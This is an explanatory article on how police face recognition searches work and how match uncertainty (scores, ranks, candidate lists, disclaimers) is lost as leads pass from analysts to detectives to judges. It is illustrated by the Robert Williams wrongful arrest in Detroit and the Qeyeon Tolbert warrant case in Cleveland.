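# How match uncertainty disappears as face search leads pass between analysts, detectives and agencies

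## What a face search returns and what its warnings say

Police use face search to look for a name when all they have is a picture, such as a still from a shop's security camera. Software compares that picture, the probe image, with a database of photographs of known people, the gallery, and returns the faces that resemble it most. The gallery may hold booking photos, driver's license photos or pictures that a company has copied from the internet. The search alone does not identify the person in the still. Someone has to look through the faces, decide whether one of them could be that person, and pass the name to whoever is investigating the crime.

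The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida set up the first police face search system in 2001. By 2016, more than 240 agencies were searching it about 8,000 times a month, and over a quarter of American police departments had access to a face search database. Those figures come from Clare Garvie, who wrote a guide to the technology for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) in 2023.

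Most agencies treat the result as an investigative lead, a name worth looking into, and accept that it does not by itself justify an arrest. But the name then passes from an analyst to a detective, who may work for a different agency, and eventually from an officer to a judge. A list of lookalikes can reach the judge as one name and a statement that police have identified the suspect. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a friend-of-the-court filing in an Ohio case by the ACLU and three allied organizations, reports at least 14 known wrongful arrests that followed from police reliance on wrong results. The brief supports the defendant, but its count covers only the cases that have come to light.

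### From one photograph to a list of faces

A face search starts with a picture. If it comes from video, an officer picks the frame. The less of the face the picture shows, the less reliable the results are. The United States has no common minimum standard for these probe images, and many systems let the user edit them before searching. Garvie found that some investigators had pasted another person's eyes over a suspect's closed ones, and others had replaced an open mouth and chin with the lower half of a face from the internet. The software cannot distinguish the added pixels from the original ones.

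The next steps are the same in nearly every product. Patrick Grother, who leads face recognition testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes them in *Face Recognition*, his slides for a June talk (Grother, 2026). The software finds the face in the picture and lines it up. A neural network then turns it into a template, a string of numbers that stands for that face. Every photograph in the gallery already has its own template. The software compares the probe's template with each of them and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then sorts the gallery by score to produce the candidate list, with the closest face at the top.

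The number of faces a search returns depends mostly on its settings. Garvie gives a range from none to hundreds. The ACLU lawyers quote a Detroit police employee who testified that the number for his department was "anywhere up to 10 to 100 or 500". At most one person on the list is the person in the probe image, who may appear at any rank or not at all.

### Lists with a cutoff and lists without one

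A face search system can limit how much of the ranking a user sees in two ways. Grother illustrates them with one search and eight scores, from 3.142 down to 0.016. In the first, the software returns the top eight faces whatever their scores. In the second, the system's owner sets a threshold, here 3.0, and the software returns only the faces that score above it, in this case one. Grother compares the first to an ordinary text search, where people expect to read through the results, and the second to pressing "I'm Feeling Lucky".

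The difference matters most when the culprit is not in the gallery. A search with a threshold should then return no candidates, and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain makes this a requirement in its report on the vendor Cognitec's search software (NPL, 2025). A top-eight search still returns eight faces, all of them wrong, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this situation at 100 percent. Any filtering has to be done by the person who reads the list.

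Some products fall in between, letting the user lower the threshold when a search returns nothing. In Grother's sketch of Clearview AI, which searches images from the internet, a search at a threshold of 45 returns no faces. The user may then lower the threshold to 42, which returns two faces with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. Both become leads for a human to compare. A detective who later receives one of those names cannot know that the first search found nobody unless someone recorded it.

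NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) uses a threshold of zero to represent "investigation" and any higher threshold to represent "identification". NIST measures these two kinds of search differently. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return somebody anyway. For what it calls "lead generation", NIST looks at how the miss rate falls as the user reads further down the list.

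According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese firm NEC missed only 0.15 percent of the people it should have found, at a set false alarm rate. Police searches will often miss more. NIST cautioned in 2020 that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The algorithms in NIST's 2019 *Face Recognition Vendor Test* were prototypes from vendors' laboratories, and a department may be running older software.

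Grother's more recent results show where errors remain. He added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. Photos of him in deep shadow, and one in full profile, still returned the portrait in first place with a high score. A few others did worse. One did not return it in the top 50, another returned it with only one algorithm, at rank 15, and a third returned it first but with a weak score. These results come from one man's face, so they show what can happen but not how often. Age is a more systematic problem. Clearview's February 2024 algorithm, searching 1.6 million airport entry photos, missed 15.5 percent of females and 22.3 percent of males when the gallery photo dated from their early teens and the probe image was ten years newer.

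Grother writes that face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photo is not too old, the image is unmanipulated and quality problems are limited. Even then, he makes exceptions for twins and covered faces, among others. An analyst can check most of these conditions, but not whether the unidentified person is in the gallery.

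### Why bigger galleries hold closer lookalikes

Suppose the software compares two photos of different people. There is some small chance that they score above the threshold anyway, which NIST calls the false match rate, or FMR. A search of a gallery of N people makes N such comparisons, and for the search to come back clean every one of them has to go right. So the chance of at least one false match is

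FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where FPIR is the false positive identification rate from above. When the result is small it is close to N times FMR, which means that ten times as many people in the gallery give ten times the chance of a false match.

In Grother's example, a casino keeps photos of 500 known cheats and sets its software to a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, so the casino should expect five false alarms on a day with 10,000 visitors. At the same setting, the formula predicts about 12 false matches in every search of a gallery of 12 million. Raising the threshold, the usual remedy, also removes some true matches. Grother notes that some algorithms don't follow the formula, and their false positive rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.

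A top-eight list has no threshold to raise, and the strangers on it tend to look more like the culprit as the database grows. The eight closest lookalikes in a town's mugshot file may not look much like him, but the eight closest among 12 million people probably do, and the analyst has to tell them apart from him by eye.

Clearview's gallery holds more than 70 billion images, and ACLU lawyers argue that any search of it therefore has a high chance of producing false positives. A larger gallery does raise that chance, but the number of images alone doesn't determine how high it is. Many of the images show the same people, and the false match rate at the user's chosen threshold matters just as much.

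The makeup of the gallery also affects the number of false positives, because software tends to confuse people of the same sex, age and origin. In another of Grother's examples, the gallery has 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from a second group, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. If each group is the subject of a thousand searches for people who are not in the gallery, the searches return about 200 false positives for the first group and 8 for the second.

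### Why a score is not a probability

A high score does not by itself mean a high chance that two photos show the same person, because each vendor uses its own scale. Grother ran four algorithms on photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Idemia's 2024 algorithm scored them at 6803.72 and Paravision's 2025 algorithm at 0.4118. Both count as strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score that high. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but was a failed match, because about one in 500 pairs of strangers would reach it. When NPL (2025) tested Idemia's software for police searches, the thresholds in its analysis included 3052 and 3981.

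Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 100 would not solve the problem, because the chance that a person with a given score is the culprit also depends on the gallery. Suppose that one pair of strangers in a million reaches a certain score, and that the culprit is in the gallery and reaches it too. In the casino's file of 500 people, he is almost certainly the only one who does. In a gallery of 12 million, by the simple formula above, about 12 strangers also reach it, so a person picked from those 13 has about an 8 percent chance of being the culprit. If the culprit is not in the gallery, the chance is zero.

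So the probability that a match is the culprit depends on the size of the gallery and how likely the culprit was to be in it, neither of which can be learned by comparing two photos. Even Garvie, a critic of the technology who knows the field, repeats a description of a 75 percent "match" as the equivalent of an eyewitness who is 75 percent sure. That overstates what the number means, because the witness is judging who the person is, while the software has only measured how alike two pictures are. The phrase "93 percent match", from a case in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, invites the same mistake.

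### From the list to the judge

The analyst who reviews the list then picks a face or rejects them all. The Department of Justice, in best practices written with the Department of Homeland Security, advises police to review the top candidates by hand before focusing on one. Analysts vary in how well they do this, and people are poor at matching strangers' faces. Arrest records may appear next to the photos, and Garvie points out that an analyst may end up matching the crime to a candidate's record instead of comparing faces. Most jurisdictions don't require analysts to be trained or to record how they reached a conclusion.

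If the analyst settles on someone, the detective gets a lead report, which may be a form or just an email. The two sometimes work in the same building, but often the analyst works for the state police or a fusion center, a state or regional office that gathers information from federal, state and local agencies and shares it among them. Many fusion centers also run face searches for police departments that have no software or trained staff of their own. The detective may never have seen the candidate list and may not know which software produced it. According to local press coverage that the ACLU lawyers cite, the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center has a policy that its face search reports serve only to generate leads and cannot be used as probable cause, the level of evidence that an arrest or a search warrant requires.

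The detective is then supposed to find out where the person was that day, look for physical evidence and talk to people who know them. If that turns up enough, an officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement that asks a judge for a warrant. The judge usually knows only what the officer has put in it. Garvie reports that affidavits often do not mention face search explicitly. Some name only the vendor or the database, and some leave the search out.

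Nobody can say in general how often the name in a lead report is the right one. When Garvie wrote in 2023, no study had comprehensively tested the software and the human reviewer together as police use them. As an invented example, suppose a police unit runs 100 searches and each returns eight candidates, 800 faces in all. The culprit appears once in 45 of the lists and in none of the others, so 45 of the 800 candidates, or 5.6 percent, are right. The analyst reviews all the lists and sends out 65 names. Of these, 35 are right, or 54 percent, and 30 belong to people who had nothing to do with the crime.

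The analyst's review raises the chance of a correct match from about one in 18 for a face on the lists to slightly better than one in two for a name the analyst passes on. But a detective who reads the word "match" learns neither figure. The word could mean that the software put this face on a list, or that a person with some skill chose it over seven others.

The 54 percent would not carry over to another unit either. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 30 wrong names came from the 55 lists without the culprit. If the same analyst had worse camera footage, so that only 18 lists in 100 contained the culprit, the same habits would produce about 14 right names and 45 wrong ones. Only 24 percent of the names would be right, but the lead reports would look the same.

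### What doubt a result can carry, and who sees it

A face search result can indicate uncertainty in at least six ways. The table shows who usually sees each one, but agencies differ, and some detectives receive the whole list of candidates.

| Caveat | What a reader can learn from it | Analyst | Detective | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | How alike the software rates the two images | Usually sees it | Sometimes | Rarely |
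| Rank | How many faces the software placed higher | Sees it | Seldom | Rarely |
| Number of candidates | How many other people came up | Sees it | Seldom | Rarely |
| Image quality | How much of a face there was to compare | Sees it | Yes, by looking at the probe image | Only if the officer describes or attaches it |
| Hedged wording ("possible match") | That the analyst was not certain | Writes it | Usually | Only if the officer repeats it |
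| Printed disclaimer | That the sender does not vouch for the identity | Sees it | Usually | Only if the officer repeats it |

The first three caveats describe this particular search and tend to stay with the analyst. The detective mostly gets the last two, and a printed disclaimer is the same on every report. The Michigan State Police put theirs in capital letters at the top of the lead report: "It is an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest." The New York Police Department's Patrol Guide has a similar rule that also covers search warrants. Clearview prints a disclaimer on its results pages, including those sent to a Cleveland detective in the Ohio case.

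These warnings all state clearly what an officer may not do, but none indicates how often the names turn out to be wrong. Each warning's wording stays the same whether the probe image was a sharp portrait or a blur, and whether the face ranked first or fortieth in the results. A detective who has seen the same capitalized warning on 50 reports cannot tell from it which report deserves more doubt. Because the officer writes the affidavit, the judge sees the disclaimer only if the officer includes it.

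## Detroit: a state analyst's lead reaches a city detective

On January 9, 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in the driveway of his home in Farmington Hills, a Detroit suburb, while his wife and two young daughters watched. They held him for about 30 hours over the October 2018 theft of five watches from a Shinola store, which he had nothing to do with. In *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the ACLU's page on the lawsuit he later filed, his lawyers call this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow from a false face search match. Detroit police had received his name in a Michigan State Police lead report that carried the state's warning in capital letters.

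This lead is better documented than most because the state analyst and the Detroit detective both testified under oath in the lawsuit. Much of the rest of the account comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which presents the case as the plaintiff's lawyers see it. The complaint quotes police documents and public statements by city officials, but its claims about the detective's motives are allegations.

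### The picture Detroit sent

The thief spent two minutes in the store. He wore a baseball cap and mostly had his back to the cameras, though a salesperson talked with him face to face for about 25 seconds in good light. Shinola reported the theft to the Wayne State University Police, who obtained the footage and handed the case to the Detroit police on October 6, 2018. According to the complaint, the Detroit police then did nothing for five months.

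On March 8, 2019, Detroit investigator Levan Adams sent a search request to Rathe Yager, a crime intelligence analyst in the same department, who forwarded it to the Michigan State Police. Detroit had no policy on face search at the time, so it had no rule about how clear a probe image had to be.

Jennifer Coulson, a state police image examiner, took the request from a shared mailbox. It consisted of an email, a form and three photographs. According to the ACLU's *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2024), she had no other contact with Detroit about the case. She chose one photograph, cropped other people out of it and made no other changes. The complaint blames Adams for the choice of probe image, but Coulson testified that she made the final choice.

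Williams's lawyers describe the face in the image as barely visible, badly lit, turned away from the camera and partly hidden by the cap. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, later agreed that the image was blurry, but Coulson had judged it good enough to search.

### Ninth on one list and missing from another

The state's system ran three searches. Two algorithms, one from NEC and one from Rank One, compared the picture with the state's database of driver's license photos, mugshots and a few other images. The third search went to the FBI's database. Each state search returned either 243 photos or none, and the FBI search returned either 50 or none, so the length of a list did not indicate how many good matches were on it.

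NEC and Rank One each returned 243 photos. The FBI search returned nothing, and Coulson did not know why and did not ask. Williams was ninth on Rank One's list but was not on NEC's, although both algorithms had searched the same database. When his lawyer asked Coulson what she had done with that information, she answered "Nothing," and no state police rule required her to act on it.

Williams's absence from NEC's 243 results was some evidence against the lead, though nobody has measured how much. Suppose, using invented figures, that with a picture this poor NEC's algorithm would include the right man 75 percent of the time, but one of Rank One's lookalikes only 25 percent of the time. Williams's absence would then cut the odds that he was the thief to a third, so a lead with a 50 percent chance of being right would drop to 25 percent. His absence would mean less if the picture was so bad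 that NEC's algorithm often missed the right man too.

Coulson did not use the similarity scores either. They appeared directly below each photo, but she testified that she doesn't look at them because she is looking for something else. Ignoring the scores may help an examiner judge the faces more independently. But she knew that the list was ranked, so she could still tell from the order which photos the software had rated more similar.

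She compares faces feature by feature. She usually goes through about the first 25 photos when the probe image is clear, and up to about 150 when it is poorer. She could not remember how many she had compared in this case, or whether she had continued after reaching Williams. When asked what had persuaded her, she listed the placement of his features, the tips of his ears, several parts of his nose, his lips, his cheeks and the growth pattern of his facial hair, among other things.

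That is a lot of agreement to find in a face that Williams's lawyers call barely visible. It is also weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone near the top of a candidate list is likely to share many of those features with the thief. Coulson needed to find a feature that distinguished Williams from the thief, which is hard to do with a dark, blurry picture.

Coulson could also have checked whether the photo she chose from Rank One's list was current, but she did not, and she could not recall looking for others of Williams. The photo came from an expired driver's license, and the state's database holds both old and current photos. According to the complaint, Williams had a newer photo on file, which did not come up as a likely match.

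### What left the analyst's desk

Coulson recorded her comparison in a supplemental report, which the state police keep and do not send to the agency that requested the search. She writes one only when a comparison produces a lead, so she would have left no written record of why she passed over the eight photos ranked above Williams's.

She then emailed the lead report to Angela Yankowski, her supervisor's supervisor, for peer review. Yankowski agreed with it without having the supplemental report or the two lists, which was normal practice. A reviewer with only the lead report can judge whether the two photographs look alike, but not whether someone else on the lists looks more like the thief or whether one of the algorithms failed to return the man pictured in the report.

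The state police sent Detroit the lead report on March 11, 2019, with the still from the store next to Williams's old license photo. According to the complaint, it gave no score and no other candidates. The state's standard warning opened with "THIS DOCUMENT IS NOT A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION" and ended with a call for further investigation to develop probable cause. The state police had highlighted the words "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" in red.

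Coulson was just as careful in her testimony, objecting when the lawyer said her search had "identified" Williams. She said her work was meant to produce "a viable candidate", someone for the police agency to investigate further, and she accepted that the candidate could be the wrong person. Nobody from Detroit ever contacted her to ask how she had arrived at Williams.

### From "investigative lead" to "hit"

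Donald Bussa, a detective in Detroit's Third Precinct, took over the case on May 14, 2019. The file still contained the two-month-old lead from a search he had not requested. *Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (Tarrant, 2024) lists the lead report and the probe image among the case documents that Tarrant reviewed as a police practices expert for Williams.

On July 30, Bussa and a colleague showed six photos, including Williams's current license photo, to Katherine Johnston, a loss prevention contractor for Shinola. Johnston, who had seen the thief only on the store's video, picked Williams. The same day, Bussa wrote his request for an arrest warrant, which in Detroit serves as the officer's affidavit. He wrote that "Facial recognition came back with a hit for suspect Robert Julian-Borchak Williams."

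| State police lead report | Bussa's warrant request |
|---|---|
| "Not a positive identification" | "A hit" |
| "An investigative lead only" | No mention of a lead. Williams is the "suspect" |
| "Not probable cause to arrest" | No such limit. The hit is part of the case for arresting him |
| "Further investigation is needed" | Johnston's choice, with no mention that she had never seen the thief in person |

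"Hit" is ordinary police slang, and Bussa may have meant only that the search had produced a name. A prosecutor or magistrate reading it would have had trouble telling whether it meant more. Police also use the word for fingerprint and DNA database results, which are usually much stronger evidence than one face picked from a list of 243.

The software had ranked Williams ninth and Coulson had picked him, but the subject of the sentence is "facial recognition", so a reader would assume that the software had picked him. The sentence before it said that police had sent the video and stills to "Crime Intel", Detroit's own intelligence analysts. Neither sentence mentioned the Michigan State Police, so a prosecutor who wanted to question the person who made the match would not have known whom to call.

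The state police did not pass on some of the doubts about Williams, and Bussa could have learned of them only by asking. He already had the information behind others when he wrote the request.

| Fact | State analyst | Detective | Warrant request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software ranked eight photos above Williams's | Knew | Did not receive it | Absent |
| NEC's algorithm did not return him | Knew | Did not receive it | Absent |
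| The FBI search returned nobody | Knew | Did not receive it | Absent |
| Similarity score | Could see it, did not use it | Did not receive it | Absent |
| The thief's face was dark and partly hidden | Could see it | Could see it | Absent |
| The license photo had expired | Did not check | Knew, according to Williams's lawyers | Absent |
| The lead was not an identification | Sent the warning | Had the warning on file | Absent |
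| Johnston had never seen the thief in person | Not involved | Knew | Absent |

The lawyers argue that Bussa must have known about the expired license because he used the newer photo in the lineup. They also allege that he believed the thief had stolen from other stores, and that police had a license plate from those thefts that was not connected to Williams. The request did not mention the plate either.

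A supervisor had to approve the request before it left the department, and Sergeant Ray Saati signed it. According to the complaint, Bussa went to Saati, who worked in the timekeeping section and had never been an investigator, because nobody in Bussa's chain of command was in the office.

Bussa sent the request to the Wayne County Prosecutor's Office on July 31. The office approved it on August 24, and a magistrate issued the warrant the next day. Neither the prosecutors nor the magistrate had the surveillance video. It is unclear from the complaint whether the packet included a copy of the lead report, so the prosecutor's office may have had the warning. But nothing in Bussa's own account would have prompted anyone there to look for it. Christopher Graveline, a senior Detroit police official, later said the request described the theft and the stolen goods, and mentioned that a video existed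 and that someone from the security firm had picked out Williams.

### How the detective and the city explained it

In the ACLU's *Deposition of Det. Donald Bussa* (2024), Bussa testified that he received no training when he became a detective in 2019. Nobody had taught him about face search or photo lineups, and he had learned about warrant requests only informally, from colleagues. When he did not know how to do something, he asked other detectives, who gave different answers, and he tended to follow the one he trusted most. He had last read the department's manual in 2008.

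Poor training partly explains the lineup and the thin warrant request, but it explains the missing warning less well, because the warning was in plain English. Police had received similar warnings in most of the known wrongful arrests, according to the ACLU of Maryland. It is more plausible that Bussa thought he had done what the warning required. It called for further investigation without saying what would count, and he had arranged a lineup in which someone chose the same man. If he saw that as confirmation, he may have felt that the warning no longer applied.

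Bussa also testified that he understood probable cause to mean "a preponderance of the evidence, 51 percent". Courts accept less. By his own definition, a lead that was not probable cause meant Williams had at best an even chance of being the thief. Any further evidence had to come from Johnston, who had compared Williams's face with the same poor footage that produced the lead.

At a July 2020 meeting of the Board of Police Commissioners, Craig called the case "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the request should have disclosed that the person who chose Williams was not a direct witness. Graveline made the same criticism. Their criticism was fair, but it was mostly about the lineup, and they said little about the word "hit". Williams's lawyers go further and allege that Bussa's omissions were deliberate or reckless.

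Craig has also said that if police used the technology by itself to identify someone, it would get the wrong person 96 percent of the time. That figure doesn't apply directly to the Williams lead, because a trained examiner had chosen Williams from the list.

The department's other explanation was that its rules had been too weak. In April 2019, before Bussa took the case, its intelligence unit had adopted a procedure that included image quality standards, a second examiner's review and a statement that results were "NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION". But the procedure did not bind detectives outside the unit, and it did not cover searches by the state police or leads already in the files.

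On September 19, 2019, the department adopted a stricter policy that limited face search to serious violent crimes and home invasions, which excluded searches over stolen watches. The policy did not require anyone to review warrants that police had already obtained through face search, so officers still arrested Williams in Farmington Hills more than three months later. Craig said he was convinced that adopting the policy earlier would have prevented the arrest, and it probably would have prevented the search.

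The day after the arrest, two investigators questioned Williams and showed him the page of the lead report with the still and his old license photo. He held the picture of the thief up next to his own face. According to the complaint, the investigators then realized that he was not the man. Criminal Legal News reports that one of them said, "I guess the computer got it wrong."

On January 23 the prosecutor's office dismissed the charge but reserved the right to bring it again. According to the same outlet, the office explained that a witness from the store had not yet looked at a photo lineup. Bussa had tried and failed to arrange one with employees who had been there, but his warrant request did not mention the attempt. If it had, the office could have raised this objection in August, before Williams was arrested.

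Lawrence Garcia, the city's top lawyer, told the commissioners in 2020 that Detroit would concede liability. In 2021, after Williams sued, he acknowledged police misconduct in a written statement reported by Michigan Public (2021). Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 without admitting liability, and the settlement requires the city's examiners to tell detectives, courts and lawyers what made a search less reliable, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*.

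## Cleveland: a fusion center's "likely match" becomes "an identification"

Michael Legg, a homicide detective in Cleveland, knew more about his face search lead than Bussa had known in Detroit from one candidate's photo and a warning. Legg had photos of several people, a warning on every page and an email describing one of the men as a "likely match". On February 20, 2024, he asked a judge for a warrant to search an apartment and swore in an affidavit that police had "received an identification" of their suspect. The affidavit did not mention face search.

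Police searched the apartment the next day and arrested Qeyeon Tolbert, who lived there. A grand jury indicted him for murder, but no court has yet decided whether he is guilty. Unlike Williams, he may be the man the police were looking for.

*State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), Judge Deena Calabrese's opinion for a panel of Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals, gives the fullest neutral account of the case. Brian Fallon, one of Tolbert's lawyers, attached the affidavit and the face search report when he asked the trial court to throw out the evidence (Fallon, 2024, *Defendant Tolbert's Motion to Suppress Search Warrant and All Evidence Collected*).

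### The man on the street and the man in the store

Paramedics found Blake Story dead in his bathtub on February 15, 2024, with two gunshot wounds in his back. City cameras had recorded the shooting the evening before. A man in a dark Adidas sweatshirt and pants let Story walk past him near 403 East 152nd Street, followed him and shot him twice. Five or ten minutes later he returned in different pants and seemed to be looking for something on the ground. According to the affidavit, he then ran "towards the address of 403 E 152nd Street".

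Six days later, Legg was watching live video of that address when a man left the area and walked to a store on Lakeshore Boulevard. Legg wrote that the man had the same build, hair style, clothing and walk as the shooter. Detectives collected the store's video and sent stills from it to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center.

The face search could therefore only help identify the man in the store. Whether he was also the shooter depended on the detectives' comparison of two videos. Paragraph 18 of the affidavit keeps these questions separate, describing the man in the store as "a male matching the description of the suspect". In paragraph 19 he is "the suspect male". According to paragraph 20, the police received an identification of the suspect from "the recovered surveillance video", which a judge could easily take to mean the video of the shooting. Tolbert's lawyers later complained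 that the paragraph did not make clear which video this was.

The two doubts compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was an 80 percent chance that the man in the store was Tolbert and a 70 percent chance that the man in the store was the shooter. If the two were independent, the chance that both were true would be 56 percent. A reader could not work this out from paragraph 20, which treats the man in the store as the suspect and his name as known.

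### Three descriptions of one search

The man entered the store at about 10:53 a.m. on February 20, and a judge signed the warrant the same day. In between, someone at the fusion center searched Clearview's gallery and prepared a report for someone at the city other than Legg. Someone then forwarded the center's email to Legg.

The Clearview report has eight numbered results. Two link to the same Instagram post, one to an Instagram account, three to YouTube videos and two to photo galleries inside Clearview's own application. No similarity scores are legible in the scanned copy in the court file. The ACLU lawyers count "at least eight" candidate photos and cite hearing testimony about "multiple photos of multiple people". If both pictures from the Instagram post show the same man, the results show fewer than eight people.

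The email named one person, describing a "likely match for Qeyeon Tolbert" based on "similar facial features" between the still and a booking photo. The judge then received Legg's version in paragraph 20 of the affidavit.

| | Clearview report | Fusion center's email, as quoted in court | Legg's affidavit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | At least eight photos, of more than one person | "Likely match for Qeyeon Tolbert" | "An identification" |
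| Basis | A face search | "Similar facial features" in the still and a booking photo | "The recovered surveillance video" |
| Stated source | Clearview | The fusion center | "The Fusion center" |
| Stated doubt | A lead that investigators must verify | "Likely" | None |

The email reduced the list to one name and gave a reason, which made the result sound firmer. That is reasonable if a person compared the faces, because the comparison adds evidence that the software did not have. But nobody has published how often the center's likely matches are right. Like Coulson's list of features in Detroit, "similar facial features" is also weak support, because the other candidates probably had them too.

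Legg then left out the word "likely", the reason, the other candidates, the disclaimer and any mention of the search. He kept the name of the fusion center, which may have made the omissions more misleading. Fusion centers handle many kinds of information, so a judge could have supposed that the identification came from a fingerprint or from an officer who knew the man.

The ACLU lawyers compare this to *Pinkney v. Meadville*, a Pennsylvania case in which an eyewitness said that a man in a photo looked "an awful lot like" the person who had thrown a punch in a bar. The officer wrote that the witness had "recognized" him, and a federal court held that this was misleading. The comparison is a good one because each officer was given a hedged statement and swore to an unhedged one. Legg could have kept the hedge by including the word "likely."

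### A disclaimer that forbids its own disclosure

The disclaimer on every page of the Clearview report opens much like Michigan's warning. It describes the results as investigative leads, tells police not to rely solely on them for an arrest, and requires investigators to "independently verify identifications". The rest is about secrecy, stating that the report is "for internal use only", that police should not share it outside "the user's agency", and that they may not use the results as "admissible evidence in a court of law or any court filing".

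This warning is weaker than Michigan's. It doesn't explain why anyone should doubt the results, and unlike Michigan's it doesn't state that they are not a positive identification. It even uses the word "identifications" for what investigators have to verify. The ACLU lawyers argue that Legg had an express disclaimer that face search does not provide identifications, but the page doesn't go that far. It does make clear that the results still had to be checked.

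Clearview's website has a better explanation, which Fallon attached to his motion. It warns that results may mix pictures of the person in the probe image with pictures of "other similar looking individuals", and that a poor probe image makes the results less accurate. The pages that went to the police did not include this warning, which would have been useful there.

The secrecy clauses create a different problem. In the most honest version of paragraph 20, Legg would have written that a face search returned several people, that someone at the fusion center thought one of them was a likely match, and that Clearview describes such results as leads. But the disclaimer seems to prohibit putting search results in a document for a judge, so an officer who takes it literally has to leave the search out.

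But an officer who leaves a face search out of an affidavit should also leave out the name it produced. Legg used the name and omitted its source, which also breaks the rule, though less visibly. So the disclaimer gives a candid officer a reason to hesitate but does little to stop a less candid one. It is badly designed, and it probably does encourage police to omit face search from their affidavits.

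Neither the appeals court's opinion nor the ACLU's briefs report that Legg gave the disclaimer as his reason for leaving Clearview out of the affidavit, so its influence on him is unclear. The disclaimer also cannot explain his use of the word "identification". He could have kept Clearview out of the affidavit by writing that police "received a lead" from the fusion center, which would have been accurate.

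The disclaimer is also hard to apply to a fusion center. The person who ran the search worked there and prepared the report for someone at the city of Cleveland. If "the user's agency" means the fusion center, the center had already broken the rule by sending the report to the police.

Prosecutors answer that an application for a warrant is not a "court filing" that requires "admissible evidence". They have a point, because judges often issue warrants based on hearsay that might be inadmissible at trial, and the legal standard is only a "fair probability" that police will find evidence in the place they want to search. But if the prosecutors are right, the disclaimer did not prevent Legg from telling the judge about the face search, and the best excuse for leaving it out no longer holds.

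The trial court took the opposite view, that a warrant application is a court filing. On that reading, officers could not use a Clearview lead in an affidavit however carefully they described it, so Legg should not have used the result at all. That seems too strict, since a judge who knows what a lead is can decide how much weight to give it. The ACLU lawyers say their argument works on either reading, because the judge needed to know that the "identification" came from a face search.

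### How much the other evidence could carry

Police can get a search warrant without knowing who committed the crime, but they need probable cause to believe that evidence is in a particular place. Here, that place was Apartment 1 in a three-story building with several units. The videos connected the suspect to the building, but the only link to Apartment 1 was the statement in paragraph 20 that the identified man was on parole at that address.

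Ohio's attorney general, who supported the prosecutors in the first appeal, argued that the parole record justified the warrant independently. The ACLU lawyers replied that police had looked up Tolbert's parole record only because the face search had given them his name. If a court strikes out the identification, nobody is left in the affidavit whose address the police could have looked up. (The attorney general's office had itself told a reporter that Clearview results were "merely an investigative lead". Cleveland.com published the remark on the day police searched the apartment.)

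The lawyers argue convincingly about the affidavit, but they give too little weight to the parole address as evidence of who the man in the store was. Detectives had seen the man walk from the area of 403 East 152nd Street before they knew his name. A face search then produced a man whose parole address, according to Legg, was in that building. A lookalike with no connection to the case would be very unlikely to live there.

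Suppose, using invented figures, that the right man had a one in ten chance of having that address on a parole record and a random lookalike had a one in 10,000 chance. Finding the address would then raise a lead's chance of being right from 10 percent to about 99 percent.

There are some reasons to discount this. A relative in the same building might look like him, or someone might have known the candidates' addresses before choosing among them. Tolbert's lawyers also argued that the report from the Ohio Law Enforcement Gateway, a state police database, did not list the apartment as his parole address, a point the appeals court did not settle. The address is also not evidence that the man in the store had shot anyone.

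Still, the affidavit obscured the best support for the lead, which was the address where the suspect was on parole. The judge read that police had identified him and then learned the address. If Legg had called the match tentative, the judge could have seen that the address was a check on it. An accurate affidavit might well have been more persuasive.

Prosecutors now argue that paragraph 20 had "no bearing on probable cause to search" the apartment. They say paragraph 21 was enough, because it reports that police watched the suspect leave and re-enter the building by its front door, and they say that door opens directly into Apartment 1. That detail about the door appears in a police report signed by Legg, but the report is dated February 21, the day after he applied for the warrant. A judge reading the affidavit would probably have pictured a shared entrance.

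Tolbert's lawyers point to another omission. They say the camera footage from the night of the shooting shows the suspect going in and out of 363 East 152nd Street, but not 403. Legg testified that the man walked up the driveway of 403 toward the front of the house before the shooting and later reappeared from its front yard. Both accounts could be true. The judge should have heard about 363, because it weakens the link to the building police wanted to search.

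The affidavit contains errors unrelated to face search. The shooter runs north in one paragraph and south in the next. Paragraph 22 refers to interviews that took place after police sealed the premises on November 13, 2022, 15 months before Story died. Someone may have copied that paragraph from an older affidavit. The judge signed anyway, so it is unclear whether the judge would have paid much attention to an accurate description of the face search.

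In the apartment, police found a Taurus 9 mm gun, a black Adidas jumpsuit, a pair of black and white Nike Dunks and several phones. Tolbert also made statements to them. The jumpsuit resembles the clothing on the video, but the opinion does not mention any test linking the gun to Story's wounds. These finds make it more likely that the police had the right man. They have no bearing on whether the affidavit was accurate, since courts judge a warrant by what the judge had when signing it. If Tolbert shot Story, the fusion center sent a good lead, but Legg still gave the judge an inflated account of it.

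### What the detective acknowledged in court

On January 9, 2025, the trial court held a *Franks* hearing, named after a 1978 Supreme Court case that allows defendants to challenge the truth of an affidavit. The defendant must show that the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then sets that statement aside and decides whether the rest would have justified the warrant. An omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about doing so.

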